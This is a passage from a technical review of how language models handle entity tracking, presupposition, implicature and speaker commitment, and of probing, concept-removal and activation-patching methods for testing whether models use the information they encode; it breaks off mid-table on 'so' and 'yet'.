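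*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes that requirement. It replaced the boxes with natural stories, arguing that people do not normally follow objects through a list of numbered containers. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities in these stories, and language models did better than people, who made many mistakes. Poor results on boxes may therefore partly reflect an unnatural task. But natural stories may bring back cues that the boxes were meant to exclude, such as where an object is likely to be.

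### How decoders find what is in a box

A correct answer does not show that a model kept track of the boxes as it read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the boxes' contents in three decoders with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their results are for CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained further on code.

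They trained linear probes on the vector for the last token in "Box 1 contains the". One set predicted which of the seven boxes held a given object, if any. Another predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the phrase. For objects the text had mentioned, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer (chance is about 12%), while the second reached nearly 90%. A third set could detect whether the text had mentioned an object, so the vector contains some information about the other boxes' objects, but not about where they are.

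The 90% is less impressive than Tang and colleagues' chance level of 50% suggests. Most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question, so always answering "absent" would probably score much higher than 50%. The first set's low score is a null result and should be read with the usual caution, though the researchers did try the other tokens in the final phrase and the full stop before it, which gave worse results.

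Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model applies the instructions one after another in successive layers. If it did, a probe should recover a box's earlier contents in lower layers than its final contents. Instead, probes decoded both best at about the same layers. They concluded that the model collects the relevant objects all at once when the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating the boxes' contents as it reads.

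When an instruction puts objects into a box, the model's middle layers pass on the position of the right answer instead of its name. The researchers showed this by taking a vector from a text with different objects in a different order and inserting it into the original run. The model then named the object in the original text that was in the same position as the answer in the other text. Such a vector depends on how the text pairs objects with boxes, which can't be determined from any single word.

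The model handles removal more crudely. Probes could detect from the vectors in a "remove" instruction that an object had left a particular box. When the researchers erased this information from the vector for the object's name, the model again listed the object as being in the box. Erasing it from the vector for the box number had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use a mark that means "removed", regardless of which box the object left. This never causes an error in the original task, because each object is in only one box.

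Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict mistakes that the original task could not reveal. They wrote 300 examples for each of three situations and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object. They then erased the mark in those cases and counted how often the model restored the object. The table gives percentages for CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
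|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The instruction in the first situation makes no sense, and a person might also assume it was meant for Box 3. The pills are a fairer test, and the smaller model gets more than half of those cases wrong. Erasing the mark corrects most of these errors, which is strong evidence that the mark caused them. With the peach, erasing the mark helps the smaller model much less, probably because it also has to account for the order of the two instructions. The larger model almost never makes this mistake, so its 50% is based on only a few examples.

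## Presupposition, implicature and speaker commitment

A speaker can introduce an entity into a text without stating that it exists. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Jo has a cat, and a listener who didn't know about the cat will usually accept it. The sentence also has ordinary entailments, which must be true if the sentence is true, such as that an animal yawned.

Linguists use two tests to distinguish these inferences. The first is to negate the sentence, turn it into a question, or put "if" or "it's possible that" in front of it. "Jo's cat yawned", "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" all convey that Jo has a cat, but only the first conveys that an animal yawned. Linguists say that the presupposition that Jo has a cat projects. The second test is to take the inference back. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, but the speaker can add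 "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction, so the suggestion is an implicature.

| Inference | Example | Negated or in a question | If the speaker then denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Jo's cat yawned": an animal yawned | Disappears | Contradiction |
| Presupposition | "Jo's cat yawned": Jo has a cat | Survives | Contradiction |
| Implicature | "Jo ate some of the cake": Jo did not eat all of it | Disappears | No contradiction |

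The tests have exceptions. For example, a speaker can deny a presupposition after a negation, as in "Jo's cat didn't yawn, because Jo doesn't have a cat."

"Some" implicates "not all" because "all" would have been more informative. A cooperative speaker who knew that Jo ate the whole cake would have said so, so the listener concludes that Jo didn't eat all of it. Whether the implicature arises depends on the context. As *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains, "Some students passed the exam" clearly implies "not all" in reply to "Did all students pass the exam?", but it need not if the listener only wanted to know whether a minimum number had passed.

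Speaker commitment is how strongly a speaker presents a claim embedded in a sentence as true or false. "He knows that the shop is closed" commits the speaker to the shop being closed, while "he thinks that the shop is closed" doesn't commit the speaker either way. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2021) uses ratings from −3, for an event the speaker presents as not having happened, to 3, for one presented as fact. Commitment overlaps with presupposition, since "he doesn't know that the shop is closed" still conveys that it is. The construction after the verb also matters, since "she forgot that she had locked the door" means that she locked it, but "she forgot to lock the door" means that she didn't.

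### Trigger words, negation and the choice of verb

Most presuppositions come from particular words and constructions, called triggers. Triggers include possessives, verbs such as "stop" and "start", and adverbs such as "again". Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, give the example "Make America great again", which presupposes that America used to be great.

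Triggers are also very good surface cues. A rule that concludes "Jo has a cat" from any sentence containing "Jo's cat" would be right for statements, negations and questions, so it would look like knowledge of projection. Other rules could infer "not all" from every "some", or rate commitment as high for every clause after "know" and low for every clause after "I don't think". The shortcut Li describes, from a negation word to the label "contradiction", is available here too.

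Such rules fail when something else in the text overrides the word. For example, "If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets" contains "his wife" but doesn't presuppose that Theo has one. Correct predictions in these cases would be good evidence of discourse knowledge.

### Inference models on generated sentences

Most tests of presupposition and implicature use natural language inference. A model reads a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, generated about 25,500 such pairs from templates. They tested the larger BERT, a recurrent model called InferSent and, as a surface baseline, a bag-of-words model that ignores word order and adds up the GloVe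 vectors in each sentence.

The researchers trained all three models on MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs with few clear examples of presupposition or implicature. In a sample of 200 pairs, at least two of three experts agreed on only eight presuppositions and three implicatures. So anything the models got right about these inferences probably came from elsewhere, such as BERT's pretraining.

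Implicatures can have two reasonable answers. Someone who reads "Jo ate some of the cake" literally would call "Jo didn't eat all of the cake" neutral, while someone who draws the implicature would say that it follows. On "some" and "all", BERT gave the answer that fits the implicature in 55% of cases, the literal answer in 36%, and an answer that fits neither reading in 9%. Random guessing would fit neither reading a third of the time, so BERT had learned how the two words are related. But it did not apply one reading consistently. It drew the implicature more often when "some" was in the premise, and less often when either sentence contained a negation.

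The other word pairs were less informative. BERT answered as if "or" meant the same as "and", and "good" the same as "excellent". A model that does not distinguish the weaker word from the stronger cannot draw the implicature, so these results show a problem with word meaning that arises before pragmatics is involved.

With plain statements, BERT always recognised the presuppositions of possessives and "only". It also always recognised that "It is Jo who left" presupposes that someone left. It almost never recognised presuppositions about number. For example, "Both flowers that bloomed died" presupposes that exactly two flowers bloomed.

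To test projection, Jeretič and colleagues kept only examples where the model had passed two checks. It had to identify the presupposition in the plain statement, and it had to label the question "Did Jo's cat go?" as not entailing that the cat went. In the remaining examples, BERT identified the projected presupposition at least 80% of the time, and the bag-of-words model did so at least 90% of the time. The two figures cover different examples, because the bag-of-words model was at or below chance on the second check and so passed it on few items. Even so, if adding up static vectors is enough to identify these presuppositions, BERT's success is not evidence that it uses anything beyond trigger words.

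BERT's one advantage was that it alone reliably identified that "Did Jo's cat go?" conflicts with "Jo doesn't have a cat", although the negation in the second sentence is a cue for that answer. No model reliably beat chance when the hypothesis was about somebody else, as in "Amy has a cat".

Kabbara and Cheung (2022) looked more closely at the same sentences in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and broke down the scores by correct label. For presuppositions of possessives, BERT correctly classified 99.2% of entailments and 99.0% of contradictions, but only 31.5% of neutral pairs. This pattern would be expected if BERT linked possessives with "has" and negation with "contradiction", largely regardless of who owns what.

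The results of changing the names in the premise support this explanation. If the premise is about Emma's bird and the hypothesis is that Rose has a bird, the answer should be neutral. After this change, BERT's accuracy on possessives fell from 70.6% to 26.3%, and RoBERTa's fell from 64.8% to 22.6%.

The researchers also removed the possessed noun, so that "Alice's painting is amazing" became "Alice is amazing", which leaves open whether Alice has a painting. BERT was then right 62.4% of the time and RoBERTa 35.2%. Kabbara and Cheung took this to mean that the models had missed the deletion. In their breakdown, however, BERT answered "entailment" for 37.2% of the pairs before the change and only 0.4% afterwards, so it did respond to the missing possessive. In nearly all of its remaining errors, BERT answered "contradiction", probably for pairs where the hypothesis contained a negation, such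 as "Alice doesn't have a painting".

BERT's accuracy also depended on negative words for sentences like "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl". In a sample of 100 pairs, BERT was right every time the hypothesis contained "no one", as in "No one talked about Cheryl". Without "no one", its accuracy was 52.8%. This is above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, but it makes the perfect score on the other pairs much less impressive.

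Both of these studies test only the answers of models trained on the inference task, and not BERT's original vectors.

### Verbs and commitment

Jiang and de Marneffe fine-tuned the larger BERT to predict commitment ratings in seven English datasets, and it did well on most of them. On CommitmentBank, which has passages from news, fiction and conversation, the best version's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.89. But when they trained BERT only on four other datasets, mostly of news and web text, the correlation on CommitmentBank was 0.59, not much higher than the 0.50 of an older system that used hand-written rules.

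To find out what BERT had learned, they calculated a typical rating for each test sentence. In CommitmentBank, this was the average rating of training sentences with the same verb in the same environment, for example "think" under negation. BERT tended to make large errors where the typical rating was far from the true one. On a set of short sentences from several genres, BERT's error was about 0.47 points larger for each additional point of error in the typical rating.

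BERT's predictions on those short sentences also varied too little. Among sentences with the same verb, construction and polarity (negated or not), people's ratings had an average variance of 0.64, compared with 0.19 for BERT's predictions. For "convinced" without a negation, BERT always predicted between 0.7 and 1.9. That range fit most of these sentences, but it was wrong for one in which the narrator was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken". People rated that event −2, while BERT predicted 0.98.

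The phrase "I don't think" had a similar effect. It usually means that the speaker believes the opposite of what follows, and BERT learned to predict negative ratings when it appeared, even if it was elsewhere in the passage. One speaker said "I do not believe I am being unduly boastful" before claiming that hardly any of a group of things had required amendment. People gave this second claim a rating of 2.3, while BERT predicted −1.94.

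Two annotators then sorted BERT's worst errors by what a reader would have needed to judge each case correctly. In CommitmentBank, the reader needed the context for 34 of the 55 errors (62%). In the short sentences, which have little context, the reader needed it for only 12%, and the largest group (35%) required just the ordinary meaning of the verb. Jiang and de Marneffe concluded that BERT fails where pragmatic reasoning is necessary. The examples are convincing, but the annotators looked only at the largest tenth of the errors, so their counts do not show how often BERT used the context successfully.

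The typical rating would also be a useful surface baseline for the correlation of 0.89. If verb and environment alone predicted people's ratings almost as well, little of that correlation would be due to anything else in BERT's vectors.

Jiang and de Marneffe fine-tuned BERT along with a small network that receives BERT's last-layer vectors for the words that describe the event. The design resembles probing, but because of this fine-tuning it tests the model's answers, as Hou's classifier for information status does.

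### The proviso problem

Conditionals separate trigger words from presuppositions more sharply. In "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the trigger "his wife" is in the second half. Several formal theories predict that the whole sentence presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But people usually draw the stronger conclusion that Theo has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

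In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) tested which answer language models give. They started with 900 items, each pairing a conditional with an unconditional hypothesis ("Theo has a wife"), and expanded them to about 8,500 by rewording. They tested large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related encoder, both already fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They also tested one-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma models, which are very small by current standards.

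RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched people's answers on 100% of the original pairs and the theories' predictions on 0%. However, people's answer is "entailment" for all 900 pairs, and the theories always predict "neutral". A model that answered "entailment" to every pair, or whenever it found a possessive or "again", would get the same scores, so they do not show that the models interpret conditionals as people do.

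The pairs with a changed trigger phrase are a better test. From "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", readers conclude that Matt has a wetsuit. The researchers changed the second half to "John's friend will bring her wetsuit", which makes the right answer neutral. Without further training, the models recognised this in only 24 to 52% of cases. Fine-tuning on similar conditionals did not solve the problem, except that Llama got more than 80% of one group of possessives right. On sentences with "again", all four models were right less than 4% of the time after fine-tuning.

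Azin and colleagues also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to an answer. It adds up how strongly the output responds to each word's vector as the input moves from a blank baseline to the actual text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were both 99 to 100% accurate on conditionals with an altered structure. In RoBERTa, the trigger contributed 11 to 17 times as much as the average word, but in DeBERTa it contributed less than the average word. The models therefore relied on different parts of the sentence despite having the same accuracy, much as Klein found for probes.

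For most models, the trigger's contribution did not change significantly when its meaning no longer supported the hypothesis. The researchers concluded that the models rely more on the trigger phrase's position than on its meaning. Integrated gradients use the model's internal computations to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer. A word can contribute little even if the vectors contain everything needed to interpret it, so this study, too, does not test what a probe could decode.

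### Pragmatic ability across training stages

Newer and larger models do much better on such tasks, and researchers have begun to ask when in training the ability appears. Chatbots are usually trained in three stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference tuning makes it favour answers that people or other models prefer. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models from these stages, with up to 70 billion parameters.

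Each of their 1,300 examples has a short conversation with two possible replies. In one example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" on a Friday. One reply is that the speaker has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke. The model must explain what the speaker intends with a reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then compares the explanation with a reference text and scores it out of ten.

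Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6, and scores after preference tuning were generally 8 or higher. In direct comparisons, the preference-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 beat the base version 89% of the time. The fine-tuning stage before preference tuning did not always help. For the largest OLMo-2, GPT-4.1 chose the base model's explanations over the fine-tuned model's in 57% of cases.

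These scores partly measure how well a model writes explanations, a skill the later stages train directly. Human ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, but people may also prefer well-written explanations. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better writing rather than better understanding of the speaker.

Laura Ruis and colleagues published a simpler test in 2023 that avoids this problem. The model only has to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. In their experiments, GPT-3 reached 57.7%, little better than guessing. Yu and colleagues ran the same test on newer base models. The three OLMo-2 models scored between 70.5 and 75.5%, and even a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 63.8%. Since these models had not been fine-tuned, ordinary pretraining must have given them some ability to interpret indirect replies.

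Large chatbots now come close to people on some tests. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a guessing game in which a clue such as "early winter" stands for a number between 0 (hot) and 100 (cold). The best models guessed the number about as accurately as people, while smaller ones did worse. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some of the strongest models approach human performance on selected implicature tests, but that smaller ones often take replies literally. These results are based on the models' answers, so they make it likely that the larger models contain the relevant information somewhere, but do not show in which layer or token.

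### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The earlier failures have two possible explanations. BERT and similar models may lack the knowledge, which would explain why BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms and ignored a speaker's admission of being mistaken. Or the pretrained vectors may contain the knowledge, but the models learned during fine-tuning to answer without it. MultiNLI has few clear presuppositions, and CommitmentBank supplied only 250 training passages. With so little relevant data, a model may learn only the cue that works most often.

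In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, "Someone misled a particular person to do a particular thing" conveys that the person did it, and people rated the event 2.7. BERT predicted −1.6, apparently because its fine-tuning data contained "mislead" only where the embedded event had not happened. Pretraining may never have taught BERT what this construction means, or a few dozen fine-tuning examples may have overridden what it had learned. The researchers expected more examples to fix the error, but such a fix would not show which explanation is right.

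Azin and colleagues found a case where fine-tuning seems to have made models worse. They tested models on conditionals with "again" in which only irrelevant context had been changed. Before fine-tuning, every model except Gemma was more than 80% accurate. Afterwards, Llama scored 47% and the other three scored below 15%. They traced the drop to training examples where "again" happened to occur with the label "neutral". This suggests that a fine-tuned model's poor score can hide an ability it had before. But the right answer was always "entailment", so the earlier scores may also have come from a bias toward that answer.

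In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to interpret indirect replies, such as "Can birds fly?" in answer to "Can you make a cake?" Some models learned only the correct label, while others also learned to write out the reasoning first. Learning to write out the reasoning raised accuracy by 11.12% on implicatures and by 16.10% on tasks absent from the training data, including presupposition.

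The models had no training on presupposition, so the second result suggests that they already had some relevant knowledge and that writing out the reasoning helped them use it. However, they were compared with models trained only on labels, and part of the difference could be because label training made those models worse at other tasks. The study tests only the models' answers, not their embeddings.

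Probing frozen vectors would be a more direct way to decide between the two readings. For presupposition, a test could compare "If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets" with "Because Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets", and with versions that begin "If Theo is a teacher" and "Because Theo is a teacher". All four contain "his wife", but only the combination of "if" and "married" removes the presupposition, so a probe could not find the answer from any single word. If a probe on BERT before fine-tuning could learn this distinction and apply it to new wording, the fine-tuned model's failures would look like failures to use knowledge that BERT already had.

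Few researchers have trained probes of this kind for presupposition or implicature. The closest study, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), probes six models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters for what the sender of a message wants. In each message, someone presents something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message end identically and differ only in the words before that ending. The probe's input is the vector at the point where the model is about to reply.

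In the first experiment, the sender more or less states the wish, for example by asking the model to be blunt. Kwon used eight wordings for each wish and always tested the probe on a wording it had not been trained on. On Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% in layer 6 to 100% in layer 24. A classifier that used word counts scored 48%, or about chance. The probe reached 99% on base versions of Qwen and Llama, so the models had learned the distinction before any fine-tuning. But word counts are a weak baseline because they miss the similarity in meaning between words such as "flaws" and "mistakes", and averaged static embeddings would be harder to beat.

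The second experiment is closer to implicature, because the sender never says what response they want. A present for the sender's mother suggests that they want appreciation, while a portfolio piece suggests that they want criticism. The probe was right 87 to 95% of the time across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts. In distinguishing people who want someone to listen to a difficulty from people who want it solved, the probe was right 71 to 86% of the time, compared with 57%.

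Kwon checked whether the probe had only detected warmth, since birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones was 83% accurate with Qwen but only 63% with Llama (chance is 50%). The vectors therefore seem to contain something about the sender's wish beyond the message's tone, although in Llama much of what the first probe used may not carry over to other contexts.

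The models did not always use this information in their replies. When people signalled that they only wanted recognition, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still offered feedback in 35% of its replies, even though a probe could identify the wish perfectly from the model's vectors.

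## From information present to information used

Kwon's experiment showed that a property can be decodable from a model's vectors without determining what the model writes. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property in the vectors and check whether the output changes too. They call this change an intervention.

A transformer's vectors can be expected to contain unused information, because each layer adds to the vectors it receives and nothing forces it to delete what later layers don't need. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small decoders texts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", some of which also described shapes. The vectors encoded how the two colours were related about as strongly when the question concerned shapes as when it concerned colours. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the same edit to this information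 helped the model select the right answer with one type of prompt and hindered it with another, so even when a model uses a property, its effect can depend on the task.

### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help them with their task. They trained some networks on MultiNLI's inference task using only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the right label. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense. They ran the same test for whether the subject was singular and for whether the object was singular.

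The restriction made almost no difference. For a recurrent network that averages its vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense (chance is 50%) was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on the subject's number was 78.8% and 79.5%, respectively.

Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. Again, it hardly mattered whether tense could help with the task. In another experiment, a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect the added letter well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this useless information.

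The experiments show that a probe's accuracy can be the same whether or not a property is useful to the model. They don't show that language models ignore discourse, because the models tested were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, trained for a single task. A language model has to predict every kind of word, so it is hard to name a discourse property that would be useless to it.

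### Removing a property

If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when its vectors no longer contain part of speech. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the property in repeated steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. For one direction w of length 1, each vector h becomes h′ = h − (w · h)w, so the probe's weighted sum is now zero for every vector.
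3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions as well. Repeat until a new probe does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually encode the same information. Each round can remove one direction per label, so removing a property with many labels quickly uses up a vector's 768 dimensions.

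Any large change to the vectors could harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they attached the correct label to each changed vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the earlier drop. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, as percentages except for the number of directions. BERT received the text without masks, so it only had to reproduce words that were already in its input, and it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

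| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal | Words right with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
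| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe finds the starts and ends of phrases with more than 83% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the most common label. Removing this information from BERT's output layer did no harm, so that layer does not need it, although earlier layers may. When the researchers masked the words and removed the information from earlier layers, the effect was largest in layers 5 to 7.

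Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction is close to zero. But raw accuracy is a poor measure here, since always answering "no named entity" is right 86% of the time. Ranking the probes by their gain over the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 from the same data. That correlation isn't reliable either, because there are only six properties and those with more labels had more directions removed. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without being useful to the next step.

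None of the six properties concerns discourse, but the results are relevant to removing discourse relations because many connectives are conjunctions. With masked words, removing the 12 parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict words such as "rotate" in place of "and". An attempt to remove a discourse relation could therefore ruin the prediction of connectives merely by damaging part-of-speech information.

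### Damage to correlated information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such damage can occur even under ideal conditions. They considered vectors in which some numbers encode the property perfectly and others encode something else, so a linear probe could ignore the other numbers without losing accuracy. But if those numbers correlate with the property among the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, a probe trained to keep the two labels as far apart as possible will use them. The removal step then deletes a mixture of the property and the other information.

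For example, suppose a vector has one number for contrast and one for negation, and the probe gives contrast twice the weight of negation. A sentence with a contrast but no negation starts as (1, 0). After the removal it is (0.2, −0.4), so some of the contrast remains and the number for negation is wrong. A model that used only negation would now change its output, and a researcher might conclude that it had been using contrast. Another round of removal would erase both numbers.

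Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on four datasets, including MultiNLI with negation as the property to remove. The stronger the correlation between the property and the task, the more useful information the method destroyed, until the classifier performed no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues had warned that their probes could rely on correlated features. Restoring the labels does not fully solve the problem, because a retrained output layer can use the labels to make up for other losses.

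Later methods remove much less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average vector of all other examples to the average vector of examples with that label. The method in *LEACE* (2023) changes the vectors as little as possible while making their average the same for every label. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the vectors. Making the averages equal for part of speech in BERT required removing 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the repeated probes.

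*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal. The figures in brackets are the results of removing the same number of random directions instead. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

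| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the newer methods, removing random directions does almost no damage, and removing each property still has an effect. The effect is far smaller than it first seemed. For dependency labels, it is 7 to 15 points instead of 85 or more.

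The layer where a probe best predicts a property may not be the one where that property matters most to the output. Removing part of speech from a single layer with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

Even a minimal removal can't separate a discourse relation from a cue that correlates with it. If contrasts contain more negations than other relations, making the relations' average vectors equal also removes some of the information about negation. The researcher has to balance the texts for such cues first, as Klein's results on correlated attributes also suggest.

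### Swapping vectors between two texts

In activation patching, which needs no probe, a researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, saves an internal vector from the first run, and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the vector contains something the model uses. Li and colleagues used this method to edit the model's representations of the beakers, and Tang and colleagues used it for the boxes.

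Patching inserts a vector that the model computed for another text, whereas removal can create vectors that no text would produce. But patching transfers everything that differs between the two texts at that point, so the more they differ, the less specific the result. Random controls are still useful. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), patching the features that a probe ranked highest had strong effects in only one model, Llama 3.1. Patching random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

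### Circuits for discourse relations

*Discursive Circuits* applies patching to discourse relations. Miao and Kan wanted to find a circuit, meaning a small set of connections inside GPT-2 medium that is enough to produce a behaviour. In their task, the model reads two possible endings and then the start of a text, and has to choose an ending:

- Bob is hungry, so … he goes to the canteen.
- Bob is hungry, but … the canteen is closed.

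The first clause and the two endings stay the same while the connective changes. For each relation, the researchers took the original text from an annotated corpus and chose five connectives that signal other relations. GPT-4o-mini wrote an ending to suit each connective. The full dataset has 27,754 examples.

A connection runs from one component of the model, such as an attention head, to a component in a later layer, and passes on what the first contributes to the second one's input. Let x be the text with the original connective and x′ the text with the other one. L is the model's score for the original ending minus its score for the alternative. The effect of a connection e is

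g(e) = L(x′, with e taken from the run on x) − L(x′)

GPT-2 medium has too many connections to patch each one separately, so Miao and Kan used an approximation:

g(e) ≈ (z − z′) · ∇L(x′)

Here z and z′ are the outputs of the earlier component in the runs on x and x′. The gradient ∇L(x′) measures how strongly L responds to small changes in the later component's input. Two runs and one gradient calculation can estimate the effect of every connection, which made the search about a thousand times faster.

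They averaged the effects over 32 examples of a relation and kept the connections with the largest effects, positive or negative. Then they patched these connections into the run on x′ and divided the resulting L by its value for the whole model on x. This ratio, called faithfulness, is negative at first because the unpatched model prefers the alternative ending. A faithfulness of 100% means patching has fully restored the original preference.

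Across 13 relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank, patching about 200 connections restored around 90% of the preference. Patching 200 random connections restored almost none of it, and random patching began to help only beyond 1,000 connections. A stricter comparison used a known circuit for predicting names, which completes "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". Recovery with this circuit levelled off at about 50%, although for conjunction and equivalence it did as well as the discourse circuits or better.

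The circuits also worked on other corpora. Miao and Kan tested them on a newer corpus in the style of the Penn Discourse Treebank, on RST annotations, and on chat between board game players, annotated under a third scheme, SDRT. With about 200 connections, the circuits did nearly as well as those found directly on each corpus. The chat was hardest, and circuits with 100 connections reached only 50% on it.

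Shared connectives make this transfer less surprising. To build the new examples, the researchers mapped each RST or SDRT relation to one from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), then took the connectives from the same list. An SDRT explanation and a PDTB reason therefore both appear with "because". A circuit that responded to that word would transfer between the schemes even if it did not capture what the annotators meant by the relation.

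Fine-tuning limits what the circuits show about ordinary GPT-2. After GPT-2 had learned only the format of the task, by choosing between a real ending and an unrelated one, its accuracy was about chance, at 46% for the original connectives and 58% for the others. Its accuracy reached 80% on both after training on half of the examples from the Penn Discourse Treebank. The circuits describe this trained model, and the connections may have acquired their role during that training.

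The machine-written endings may also contain cues. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to make the relation as obvious as possible, and to use negation or other signs of contrast when the connective signaled a comparison. After a clause about supervisors getting a pay raise and the word "but", it wrote that "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". A model could learn to match "but" with endings that contain "not". The circuits behaved similarly on 65 endings that one of the researchers wrote by hand, but people also use negation to mark contrast, so those endings may contain the same cue.

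The most serious problem is that the two texts differ only in their connective. Patching can transfer only information that comes from this difference, so the circuit has to carry something about the connective. It may carry only which word it was, while other parts of the model match that word with an ending. Neither comparison rules this out, because random connections perform no specific task and the circuit for names does not have to recognise connectives. A better comparison would be a circuit for an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first ending after "so" and the second after "but".

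The circuits for any two relations also share 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, but the size of this overlap does not predict how well one circuit works for the other's relation. The model may use many of the shared connections just to read the two options and choose one.

### "So" and "yet" in larger models

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used larger models and fewer relations. They compared causation, where an action has its expected result, with antithesis, where the result is the opposite of what one would expect. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, both already trained to follow instructions. They had to fill a blank with "able" or "unable":

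| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | he was able to pass the exam | he was unable to pass the exam |
| She breaks rules | she was unable to join the team | she was able to join the team |

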